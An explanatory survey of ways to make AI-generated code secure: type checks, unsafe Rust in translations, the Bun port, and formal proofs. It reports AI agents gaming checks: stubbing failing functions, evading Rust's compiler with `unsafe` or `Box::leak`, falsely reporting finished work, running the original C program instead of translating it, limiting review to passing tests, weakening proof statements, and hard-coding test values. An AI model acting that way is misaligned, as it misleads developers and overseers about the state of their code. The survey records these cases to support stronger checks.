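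Livshits describes a harder problem for decoders that try to enforce security without such types. A half-written program that has not yet cleaned its input may clean it later. After the line that pastes `criterion` into the query, the model could still add a check that rejects any title with a quotation mark. A decoder that blocked the pasting would reject some safe programs, and one that waited would have to trace the data through everything written since. Livshits suggests using models that produce a whole program at once, such as diffusion models, so a checker can examine all of it. A safe query type avoids the problem with ordinary models because the checker has to look at only one argument, and no later text can repair that argument if its type is wrong.

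CodeGuard+, the decoding method that sometimes produced empty functions in the study by Dai and colleagues, more crudely requires certain text to appear in the answer. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) points out that the method returns no code if that text is missing, and that such checks do not carry over to new tasks. The paper's own method, SCS-Code, shifts the model's internal representations towards those associated with secure code. Alone or combined with CodeGuard+, it beat every other method in the comparison on the security measures, and it broke less working code than CodeGuard+ did.

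Another group of methods pairs the main model with a small model trained on security and combines their probabilities at each token. The small model can make the output worse when the code is unfamiliar to it. *CoGate* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the small model's influence whenever its confidence is low. On CWEval, this raised the chance of getting at least one working and secure program in ten attempts by up to 12.6% over an earlier method of the same kind.

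These methods change probabilities but guarantee nothing about the finished program. Developers who use commercial models usually cannot apply them, but they can change the prompt. Xu and colleagues raised CWEval scores with specific hints and found that even a general request for secure code helped frontier models substantially. The remaining failures were mostly in C++ tasks involving memory and several Python tasks.

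*LACUNA* (2026) uses a compiler to check code that a model writes while a program is running. The programmer leaves a placeholder in a program in Scala, a statically typed language, and the surrounding code fixes the type of the result. The model writes the missing code, and the compiler checks it in place before any of it runs. The new code can call any function visible from the placeholder, including the standard library. To prevent SQL injection, the programmer would still have to make only the safe database functions visible there.

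### Switching the checks off

TypeScript's `any` type turns off checking for a value, so `db.query(text as any)` would compile even if the library required a trusted query. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compares 545 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from coding agents with 269 from people, all selected because they dealt with types. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per request, compared with 0.24 for people. Agents also used more assertions, which tell the compiler to take a value's type on trust.

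The requests date from 2025 or earlier. The counts are per request, not per line, so longer requests from agents could explain part of the ninefold gap. Among the agents, Cursor added about 2.5 `any` types for each one it removed, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added.

Lee and colleagues also report that maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' requests and rejected 42.6%, while they accepted 25.3% of people's and rejected 2.6%. They had apparently not yet decided on most of the human requests. Among the decided requests, they accepted about 52% from agents and 91% from people. Lee and colleagues suggest from the overall acceptance rates that type problems may slip through more easily in agents' code, but the rates among decided requests suggest a different reading.

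*AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes how a model comes to bypass Rust's compiler. A C program reads words in a loop and keeps a pointer to each one. Language models tend to translate this into a Rust list of references to the words. The compiler rejects the list because each word is freed at the end of its loop iteration, while the list would still point to it. The proper fix is for the list to own the words. According to the paper, models often edit unrelated lines first, then either wrap the code in `unsafe` or call `Box::leak`, which deliberately never frees a piece of memory. Rust counts leaking memory as safe, so banning `unsafe` does not prevent it.

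### Unsafe code in generated Rust

Most counts of `unsafe` in model output come from translating C programs that are full of pointers. Liu and colleagues come closest to testing new code, with 104 short contest problems that GPT-4o mini translated one file at a time. Their system matches each compiler error to a repair strategy, and only 1.19% of the resulting files contained unsafe code.

In larger projects, the amount of unsafe code depends heavily on how the translation starts. *Where Does the Performance Go?* (2026) begins with raw translations of 12 C projects, in which 99.8% of the functions are labeled `unsafe`. OpenAI's Codex left that share unchanged, and the paper's method cut it to 60.5%. *SpeC2Rust* (2026) has a model rebuild each project from a specification instead of following the C code's structure, and its translations of eight projects contain no unsafe code. *Dependency-Guided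 Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (2026) reports that less than 3% of lines were unsafe on two benchmarks, and 3.39% for one model on a harder benchmark. In *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026), agents cut the unsafe blocks in the client half of a networking program from about 86 to 40. Most of the unsafe blocks left in the whole program were where it exchanged data with C code.

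These numbers cannot be ranked against each other because some count files and others count functions, lines or blocks. A count can even rise when code improves. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* leaves out the number of `unsafe` keywords because good refactoring often replaces one unsafe function with several narrow unsafe blocks, which would raise the count and make the code look worse.

The models' own counts are no substitute for type checking. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) compared models' assessments of the safety of their translations with results from the Rust compiler and a script, and the two often differed widely. OpenAI's o3-mini did poorly on this task even though it often inserted the line that forbids unsafe code.

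### The Bun port

The largest published case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, as in C. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner ported 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once. The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

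He wanted Rust because Bun kept having memory errors, even though his team ran a memory checker on every change and tested the program with random inputs around the clock.

Claude first translated every file, keeping the structure of the Zig code, and then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. For each task, one copy of Claude wrote the code and two others looked for faults in it. When Sumner asked Claude to make everything compile, it replaced some of the failing functions with empty stubs and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says the problem stopped within a few hours. Before he merged the new code, all of Bun's existing tests passed on six platforms, with none deleted or skipped.

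In July 2026 about 13,000 `unsafe` keywords remained, covering roughly 27,000 of 780,000 lines, or about 3.5%. This is close to the 4% in Android's Rust. Most of the blocks are a single line that uses a pointer from C++ or calls a C library.

Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated report on the company's site, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks one week after the merge. It estimates that programmers could turn about 9,300 of them into safe code, while about 4,000 would have to remain unsafe. Sumner's figure seven weeks later was almost the same, so little of that conversion had happened.

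The audit also lists functions that Bun's code presents as safe even though callers can use them to corrupt memory. These functions are more serious than the count, because Kern's argument holds only if every module with unsafe code is actually a safe abstraction. If Bun's unsafe lines had memory flaws at the historical rate of Android's C and C++, about one per thousand lines, there would be about 27 flaws, and ordinary code elsewhere in the program could trigger them through the faulty safe functions.

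For example, in one bug that the reviewing copies of Claude caught, the new code handed a data pipe to a C library to close. The library closes pipes a little later, but Rust freed the pipe's memory immediately, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it a second time. The compiler accepted the code because it cannot check what the C library does. The correct fix was `Box::leak`, which Liu and colleagues list as an evasion, so a blanket ban on it would have blocked the fix.

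### Generated Rust compared with C and C++

Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, come close to a controlled comparison of the languages. They took mujs, a JavaScript interpreter written in C, and put back 20 vulnerabilities that its developers had fixed over the years. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 then translated the program into Rust without any `unsafe` blocks. The researchers ran the original attacks against both versions and compared the code by hand:

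| Flaw in the C version | Number | Gone in Rust | Less serious failure | Still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors, including integer overflows that cause them | 15 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Unlimited recursion | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Logic errors | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

None of the attacks could corrupt memory in the Rust version, though some still crashed it. The two logic errors disappeared because the agents organised that part of the program differently; Rust's rules do not forbid logic errors.

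The translation achieved this but lost some correctness. It passed every test the agents could see, but only 78% of tests they had not seen, and 77% of the official JavaScript tests that the C version passes. Across the six interpreters in the study, the pass rate on unseen tests ranged from 62% to 92%. Five of the six also ran slower than the C originals, typically by 28% to 51%.

When Claude translated Bun from Zig to Rust, it copied an off-by-one error that real projects triggered. The Rust version stopped with an error where the Zig version would have written past the end of a list. Sumner notes that the Zig version would also have stopped with bounds checks on, but he had left them on only for Windows. The benefit here came from keeping bounds checks in released builds, as Rust does by default.

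A newer model can make more memory errors in C and C++ than its predecessor, as the newest proprietary models did on CWEval. Rust without `unsafe` prevents these errors whichever model writes the code, provided that the compiler and underlying libraries are sound. Rust does not by itself prevent SQL injection, because a Rust program can still paste text into a query.

### Closing the escape hatches, and what it costs

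Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a translator that adds `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, which bans unsafe Rust, to every file. If the model writes an unsafe block, the build fails and the system asks the model again, up to a set number of attempts. The compiler enforces this rule consistently and without a reviewer. But the rule does not cover the program's libraries, and wrappers that let C programs call the new code often need `unsafe`, so they have to be kept elsewhere. An agent that can edit the file can also delete the line, so the rule, like an allowlist, should be set where the agent cannot edit it. In TypeScript, a similar check can reject `any` and type assertions.

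Wang and colleagues used a separate reviewing agent to look for unsafe blocks. In one project, the translating agent reported that removing the unsafe code was infeasible, but a researcher overruled it and suggested another way. The agent then repeatedly reported that it had finished while unsafe blocks remained, until the system detected the loop and called the researcher again.

Reviewing broke down when the task was too hard. In a comparison run, agents had to translate the largest program all at once instead of feature by feature. The translating agent ran the original C program instead of translating it. In a second attempt, the manager agent, which assigned the work, told the reviewers to check only the tests that already passed. A compiler rule is harder to get around in this way because no agent can make the compiler check less.

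With the feature-by-feature method, each translation cost between $460 and $1,780, or 6 to 11 cents per line of C, and needed 1 to 11 short interventions from a person. The Bun port cost about 31 cents per line of Zig and left thousands of unsafe blocks, but Bun is a far larger program and its port used a more capable model.

People also have to review those blocks. At an illustrative five minutes each, Bun's 13,000 blocks would take one person about 1,080 hours, or half a year of work, and the 4,000 that have to stay would take about two months. A block that relies on distant code would need much longer. Even so, reviewing the blocks would take far less time than reading all 780,000 lines.

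In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line reading could not keep up with the code agents write, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Half said they required extra human review for high-risk changes. A text search for the `unsafe` keyword can find some of those changes.

Agents can do some of the reviewing. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) had language models audit the Rust code that connects programs to C and C++ libraries, where most of Bun's permanent unsafe blocks are. Repeated audits of the same code gave partly different results, so several together found more than any one alone. Agents that could read a project's bug tracker repeated what was already listed there, so developers who want new findings should not give agents access to it.

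## Generating code together with a proof

Rust's compiler enforces the same rules on every program, so it cannot confirm that a particular function returns the right answer. To check that, a programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the function must do, and a verifier accepts the code only with a proof that every possible run obeys the specification. Engineers have known how to do this for decades but have applied it to very little software because the proofs took far more work than the code.

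Language models might take over that work. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses the word vericoding for having a model write both the code and the proof from a formal specification, in contrast to vibe coding, where the model works from a loose description and no one proves the code correct.

### The maximum of a list

Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the largest number in a list. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a complete answer looks like this:

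```dafny
method Max(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures m in xs
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |xs| ==> xs[k] <= m
{
  m := xs[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |xs|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |xs|
    invariant m in xs
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> xs[k] <= m
  {
    if xs[i] > m { m := xs[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The programmer writes the contract, which consists of the `requires` and `ensures` lines. The list must have at least one item (`requires`, where `|xs|` is the list's length). The result `m` must then be in the list, and no item may be larger than `m` (`ensures`). The model writes everything between the outer braces.

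Dafny uses loop invariants, conditions that hold each time the program reaches the top of the loop, to cover every possible list. The last invariant in `Max` is that none of the first `i` items, those examined so far, is larger than `m`.

Dafny first checks that the invariants hold before the loop starts, when `i` is 1 and `m` is `xs[0]`, so the only item examined equals `m`. It then assumes that they hold at the start of an arbitrary pass and checks that they still hold at the end. Each pass sets `m` to the larger of `m` and `xs[i]`, then adds one to `i`. The new `m` is at least as large as both the old `m` and the item just examined, so it is at least as large as every item examined so far.

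When the loop ends, `i` is at least `|xs|`, and by the first invariant it is at most `|xs|`, so the two are equal. Replacing `i` with `|xs|` in the last invariant gives the last line of the contract. Dafny also proves that the loop ends, since `|xs| - i` shrinks with every pass and cannot fall below zero.

A model might instead start `m` at 0 and scan from the first item. That version passes any test whose list contains a positive number, but it returns 0 for a list of −3 and −1. Dafny rejects it because 0 may not be in the list. Dafny also rejects the correct program if the model leaves out the last invariant, because that invariant is the only information about earlier items that Dafny carries from one pass to the next. In both cases a control program sends Dafny's error message back to the model, which revises its answer.

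Bursuc and colleagues allowed five such attempts for most tasks. Their script also rejects answers that switch off the checking, for example with `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier treat a false statement as true and so lets it prove anything. The model can change its code to make the proof easier, but it cannot edit the contract.

### Solvers and proof assistants

Dafny and the Rust verifier Verus are solver-based. They translate the code, contract and invariants into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, a program that searches automatically for a case in which a formula fails. The writer supplies the invariants and a few hints, and the solver handles the rest of the proof.

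Lean is a proof assistant in which the user writes a proof as a series of commands and sees what remains to be proved after each one. The commands can call on automation, but a small program called the kernel checks every step of the resulting proof. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Dafny's users have to trust a large solver with a history of bugs, while Lean's users mainly have to trust the kernel.

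In either kind of system, a program's structure affects how hard it is to prove correct. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two Lean versions of the maximum function. One is recursive and, beyond the base case, returns the larger of the list's first item and the maximum of the rest. Its proof has the same two cases, and in the recursive case it assumes that the contract holds for the rest of the list.

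The other version uses the library function `foldl` to go through the list while keeping track of the largest number so far. It works like the Dafny loop, and its proof needs a counterpart to the invariant, namely that for any starting number and any list, the result is one of those numbers and at least as large as all of them. The contract doesn't suggest this property, so a model that has already chosen `foldl` must discover it or rewrite the program. Li and colleagues had models sketch the program and the proof together before writing either. In every combination of three benchmarks and four models, this solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two other methods.

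Yu and Martins (2026), in *Diversifying to Verify*, measured how much the choice of program affects verification. They had OpenAI models write four programs for each of 73 tasks, combining arrays or lists with recursion or loops. Every program passed 20 tests. The models then added invariants and other annotations for Why3, another solver-based verifier, and got two chances to repair them.

Of the 292 programs, 96 verified at once, and repair raised the total to 154. Recursive versions verified more often than loops (84 of 146 against 70 of 146), which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of finding invariants. For 25 tasks, some versions verified and others did not. Trying all four versions of each task solved 49 tasks, compared with 44 for the best single kind of version.

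Of the 138 programs that did not verify, 62 had only one unproved goal left, and the researchers completed the proof for one of these by hand without changing its executable code. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that a program is wrong.

### Success rates in three languages

The vericoding benchmark from September 2025 contains 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Most ask for one function, and the tasks can typically be solved in under 100 lines. Bursuc and colleagues took some specifications from existing collections and used language models to translate others between the three languages. They tested nine models on about 6,900 specifications, after removing those that failed quality checks and setting aside a large Lean collection whose specifications were weaker.

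The headline success rates are 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so the best single model did noticeably worse:

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 benchmark, any of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| 2025 benchmark, best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| AlgoVeri, GPT-5.3 Codex | 43% | 12% | 12% |

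The same caution applies to the reported progress on DafnyBench, a set of 782 finished Dafny programs for which the model must supply only the invariants and other hints. Success rose from 68% to 96% in about a year, but the 68% is for one model, Claude 3 Opus, and the 96% is for all the tested models together. The best single model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%.

The tasks also differ between the languages, which could explain the gaps. AlgoVeri, published in February 2026, avoids this by using the same 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages, such as operations on balanced trees and shortest paths in graphs, with matching contracts written by experts. Models got up to 15 rounds of repair, or eight for GPT-5.3 Codex. Dafny was still the easiest language for them. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash quickly stopped making syntax errors in Dafny and went on to fix its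 logic, but kept making syntax errors in Verus. In Lean it often cited lemmas that do not exist.

The feedback loop helped some models much more than others. Gemini's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over the 15 rounds, while the success rate of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three. For GPT-OSS-120B, starting over many times worked about as well as repairing earlier attempts.

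Models have since become much better at Dafny. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) verified 725 of the 782 DafnyBench tasks with a repair loop. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) used the verifier's result as the training reward, which raised success on DafnyBench code generation from 66.1% to 93.5%. The trained model also did better on three test sets it had not trained on, one of them in a proof language new to it.

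### Results from late 2026

Proofs about contest-sized programs are now routine for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 proved 14% of the problems in VeriContest, a set of about 1,000 Rust programming-contest problems, on its first attempt. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) later translated the code and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, with a median time of 3.4 minutes and a median cost of $1.20 per proof.

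That comparison favors the newer model, which could run Lean without limit while it worked. The team therefore tried Opus 5.5 on the benchmark's own Verus task, with up to ten attempts at each of the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 49 of them, 18 at the first attempt. Its training data may have included the published Verus proofs, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed for it to copy.

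The change is abrupt within one model family. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none in 43 attempts, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest.

In November, *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) set a harder test using 159 Rust programs that a tool translates into Lean. The agent has to prove that each program meets a human-written specification, using at most 100 tool calls. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 73% of the programs, GPT-6 Sol on 19% and Opus 4.5 on 4%. Opus 5.5 succeeded on half of the 66 larger programs. A tenth of the theorems in its proofs took up nearly half of the proof steps. Judging by their names, these theorems mostly concerned loops, recursion and invariants, the part of the proof that `Max` shows on a small scale.

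GPT-6 Sol's score is surprising because, in tests by Serbanuta and colleagues, it proved at least nine of the ten sample theorems at every effort setting. The programs differed, and so did the help the agents received. Serbanuta's agents had worked examples and up to three hours per theorem. When Li and Wang gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a general guide to the translation tool's library, with no solutions in it, the number of programs it proved rose from 17 to 51. Scores of this kind therefore depend on the help an agent gets as well as on the model.

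Whole projects are harder than single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 Lean projects built from real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. Agents had 90 minutes to write both the code and the proofs. GPT-5.5 at high effort finished 27 projects, and no other agent finished more than eight. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the specifications. Those it missed tended to depend on a few shared invariants that it never found, so a project could be mostly proved and still far from complete. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 were not in this August test and might well finish more.

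### Proving one property

Security often does not require a full proof of correct behaviour. If the programmer deletes the two `ensures` lines and the last two invariants from `Max`, Dafny still proves from the one remaining invariant that the program never reads outside the list. Dafny checks this for every program, even if nobody has written a specification.

Integer overflow shows the difference in effort. Suppose a Rust function adds up a list of 32-bit numbers in a 64-bit variable named `total`. To prove the answer right, a model needs a mathematical definition of a sum and an invariant that `total` equals the sum of the first i items. To prove that `total` never overflows, it needs only

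total ≤ i × (2³² − 1),

because each item adds at most 2³² − 1. With no more than 2³² items, `total` stays below 2⁶⁴. This invariant would also hold for a function that added nothing and returned 0.

Such proofs complement a safe language. Some attacks could still crash the Rust interpreter that Wang and colleagues tested, and a proof that a program never stops with an error could rule out those crashes.

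*Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how the company Runtime Verification tried this on part of the Linux kernel in August 2026. The team chose the code that reads the descriptions webcams send when plugged in. That code has had two serious memory flaws, in 2008 and 2024, and attackers used the later one in a chain of exploits to unlock phones. In the 2024 flaw, the code counted the items in the description to decide how much memory to set aside, then wrote more items than it had counted.

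The team used language models at every step. They copied the C code out of the kernel, rewrote it in safe Rust, and compared the two versions on the same inputs. After correcting one mistake in the translation, they found no differences in 54,019 runs. They then translated the Rust into Lean and stated two theorems about it.

The first theorem is that no input can cause undefined behaviour, such as a write outside the allocated memory. They have proved this, though for safe Rust much of it follows from the language. The second is that well-formed input never makes the program stop with an error. They have proved its core, that the counting pass never counts fewer items than the writing pass writes. The 2024 flaw violated this condition. The rest still depends on four unproved lemmas.

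The team's first version of the counting lemma looked obvious but was false. An AI prover found a counterexample in which a running total overflowed, and the team added the missing bounds.

Neither the comparison nor the proofs exposed another defect in the same code. The C and Rust versions both compute a video frame's size with a multiplication that can wrap around, so a malformed description can produce a size of zero. The comparison missed this because both versions gave the same wrong number, and the proofs missed it because that number did not compromise memory safety. The team found the defect by inspecting the value after a difference in compiler settings drew their attention to the calculation. Another developer had reported it ten days earlier.

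### Why a proof is harder to game

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, points out in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a program can be fitted to any fixed set of tests. His example is a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel agents in two weeks, which he says hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. Someone who poisons a model's training data could likewise plant flaws that a known test suite misses. A proof covers all inputs, so fitting the code to particular inputs doesn't help. A version of `Max` that recognised the testers' lists and returned stored answers would pass their tests, but Dafny would reject it.

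Second, he argues that the checker has to be independent of the model. In Lean, a small kernel checks each proof, so nobody needs to trust whoever found it. The kernel has only a few thousand lines, and other programmers have rewritten it in different languages as a cross-check. He sees a conflict of interest if one company sells both the AI and the verifier, and wants the verifier to be open source and outside any single vendor's control. Li and colleagues trace this separation of proving and checking to proof-carrying code, a 1997 proposal in which the producer of a program supplies a proof and the user checks it.

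The experiments support a narrower version of the first point. Models do try to cheat verifiers, but they do it by changing the statement to be proved or the checker's settings. Bursuc and colleagues had to block models from replacing a postcondition with `true`. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to prove in the Vero projects, graders had rejected 14% for cheating.

*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) describes a subtler trick. A theorem may state that some number is the greatest member of a set. If the agent first redefines "greatest" to mean only "a member", the theorem's text stays the same, but Lean accepts a proof of a much weaker claim.

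Lwin's system therefore compares the final theorem with the original, looks for redefined names, and lists every axiom the proof relies on. On 100 tasks from existing Lean projects, Claude Code and Codex without his system solved 93 to 100 by the benchmark's rules, but only 82 to 89 of those proofs used no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Some of the projects' own lemmas contain unproved steps, and a new proof that uses those lemmas relies on the same steps.

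With these checks in place, people can be misled only if the specification fails to capture what they want or the verifier itself has a fault. Neither lets the model fake the proof of a given statement.

De Moura also prefers proof assistants to solvers because he thinks a model learns nothing from a bare pass or fail. The evidence is mixed. Dafny returns errors that point to particular lines, and Gemini used them to nearly triple its success rate. Until recently, models did far better in Dafny than in Lean. That gap may have closed among the strongest models, since Opus 5.5 did about equally well in Verus and Lean on the problems with the longest Verus proofs.

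### Cost, speed and upkeep

The traditional objection to formal proof, its cost, no longer has much force for small programs. Serbanuta and colleagues spent $1,792 on all 1,325 theorems, and $643 when a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, tried each theorem first and Opus 5.5 tried only those Luna failed to prove.

Larger developments still need people. Lwin reports that GPT-6 Astra, working in his system, completed a 28,600-line Lean proof about a formal logic, but an operator gave it strategic guidance. Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how far their result applies to customers' code, where somebody first has to write the specifications. Writing them is probably much of the remaining effort.

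Critics also worry that verified code will be slow, and a model allowed to choose its own program may write a slow one because it can be easier to prove correct. For example, searching a sorted list item by item is easier to prove correct than binary search, and both can satisfy an ordinary contract. In the AlgoVeri tests, 56% of Gemini's Dafny answers verified, but only 40% also passed a second model's check that they used the requested algorithm. The verified answers that failed this check included simplified algorithms and attempts to cheat. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a project's algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. Across these cases, the agent proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when it had to use the original algorithms.

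One response is to prove properties of code that is already fast. Li and Wang, and Serbanuta and colleagues, run the Rust program itself and use Lean only to reason about a translation of it. The translation tools limit this approach. The tools Li and Wang used do not support unsafe code or generic types, and their translation treats decimal numbers as exact, so the proofs ignore rounding errors. In two VeriContest problems, Serbanuta's team had to replace a hash table with a search through a list.

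De Moura suggests writing a simple version that is obviously correct, then having the model write a fast one and prove that the two always agree. A Lean version of the zlib compression library is following this plan, but its fast version was unfinished when he wrote.

Proofs also need maintenance, because a change to one function can invalidate proofs in other files. De Moura stresses that a solver update or a harmless rewording of the specification can also make a working solver-based proof fail. Lean's explicit proof steps are less vulnerable to these failures, though they too can break when the code changes.

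The best answer to this objection is that proofs are cheap to redo. At the average price in the VeriContest run, redoing 100 broken proofs would cost about $135. A proof that fails during a build also alerts the developer, whereas a missing test does not. But that price comes from contest proofs, which are mostly separate from one another, while proofs in a large project share lemmas. Ye and colleagues leave testing this kind of maintenance to future work. Their agents usually kept working on a stuck proof instead of going back to change the code, which would make maintenance harder.

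## Specifications that are missing, weak or wrong

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification leaves something out, a verifier can accept a program that does the wrong thing, even when an expert wrote both. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) cites an earlier study that found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems, some caused by wrong or incomplete specifications. Now that models can find many proofs for about a dollar each, the specification is often the weakest part of the argument.

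### Three questions about a verified program

Researchers often report one number for verified code, the share of programs the verifier accepted. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the proof is tied to the stated specification, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted.

Their example is a function that returns the largest number in a list. Suppose a model writes a correct definition of the maximum, named `MaxCorrect`, in one file and the method in another. If the method has no `ensures` line, Dafny has nothing to prove about the result, and a method that always returns 0 would verify. If the method does refer to `MaxCorrect`, the definition itself can still be too weak:

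```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(xs: seq<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

method Max(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(xs, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

For the list 5, 3, 7 this method returns 0. Dafny accepts it because 0 is not negative.

To see how often the first problem occurs, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.7 in a published pipeline that has a model write Dafny and then compiles it to Python. The model made ten attempts at each problem in three sets of programming exercises:

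| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs tied to the stated specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The likely cause is the example in the pipeline's prompt, which shows a method without a postcondition followed by a list of expected results. Dafny assumes those results are correct during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Most of the programs were still correct, but the evidence for that comes from HumanEval's basic tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed, rather than from verification.

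The 1.9% figure needs more careful interpretation than the 94.7% figure. The check behind it only requires at least one `ensures` line to mention a predicate or function from the specification file. The earlier `Max` method would fail because its contract is written out in place, even though that contract fully determines the answer. A contract that refers to an always-true predicate from the file would pass. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that a missing reference does not show that a proof is meaningless.

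Their own pipeline rejects any component that fails the check, so the answer to the second question is always yes, and only the third question remains. On one set of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) on the LeetCode problems in VeriContest. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests.

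A program could pass the tests and still have a wrong specification. Of the 1,316 verified LeetCode programs that passed, only 535 had a specification that matched the benchmark's own. About a third of all verified programs therefore both behaved correctly on the tests and had a specification that someone could rely on later.

### Too weak and too strong

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, show how a specification can miss in either direction. Their example task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number is absent. Positions start at 0, and the list is 10, 20, 20, 20, 30:

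| Mistake in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Any position holding the number will do | A program that returns 3 for the number 20 verifies, though the answer is 1 |
| No allowance for −1 | Correct programs fail to verify |
| The list must be strictly increasing | The proof does not cover this list, which repeats 20 |
| The list may be unsorted | Correct programs that rely on sorting fail to verify |

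Somebody will probably notice the second and fourth mistakes because they block correct work, but the first and third let the verifier succeed. A precondition that is too strict is easy to overlook because the proof is valid, but callers may pass inputs the proof doesn't cover.

Agarwal and colleagues had agents write specifications for 581 contest problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% right, GPT-5.3 Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. GPT-5.3 Codex usually understood the problem even when its specification was wrong. The researchers could compare 187 of its wrong specifications with ordinary code, and it had solved 153 of those problems in Python. Newer models probably write better specifications, as they do proofs.

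### Testing the specification on good and bad outputs

A postcondition relates an input to an output, so a tester can check it without a program that implements it. It should accept every correct output and reject every wrong one. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Post2Exe, a tool that turns a Verus postcondition into a Rust function returning true or false, then runs that function on correct and wrong outputs. Given the list 5, 3, 7 and the wrong output 0, the weak `MaxCorrect` returns true, which exposes the flaw.

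One VeriContest problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if it is absent. An early specification did not require each position to be −1 or non-negative, so it accepted −9 and −8 as an answer. Post2Exe could convert 85% of the benchmark's postconditions, and people checked the others by hand. This step exposed 60 incomplete postconditions among roughly 1,000 problems, after human experts had reviewed the specifications.

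The bad outputs matter most. If Agarwal and colleagues had tested only inputs and outputs that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% instead of 57.8%. They took many of their bad cases from Codeforces, a contest site where competitors write inputs to break one another's solutions. Xie and colleagues generated a median of 2,610 bad cases per problem by running deliberately flawed programs and altering correct answers. Asking a language model to judge the specification is a poor substitute for these tests. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged 191 of its own specifications in which the tests had found an error, it approved 49.

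Like any test, this one can reveal a missing condition only if somebody supplies an output that violates that condition. If no test has Ana searching a database that also holds Bob's records, a specification of `find_records` that omits the owner condition will pass.

### Changing the code

MutDafny, a tool by Amaral and colleagues, tests specifications by making a small change to a verified program, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a statement, and running Dafny again. If the altered program still verifies, the specification may be too weak to rule out the change.

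One weak specification was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. When the tool deletes the step that adds elements, the function always returns an empty list, and Dafny still accepts it. The repair is to require that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

MutDafny produced 118,458 altered versions of 794 Dafny programs, and the specifications caught an average of 82% per program. One person then examined 284 of the versions they missed, from 24 files. Of these, 77 pointed to real weaknesses in a total of five specifications, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, and 50 were inconclusive. This took eight hours. At the same speed, examining all 11,035 missed versions in methods with postconditions would take more than 300 hours.

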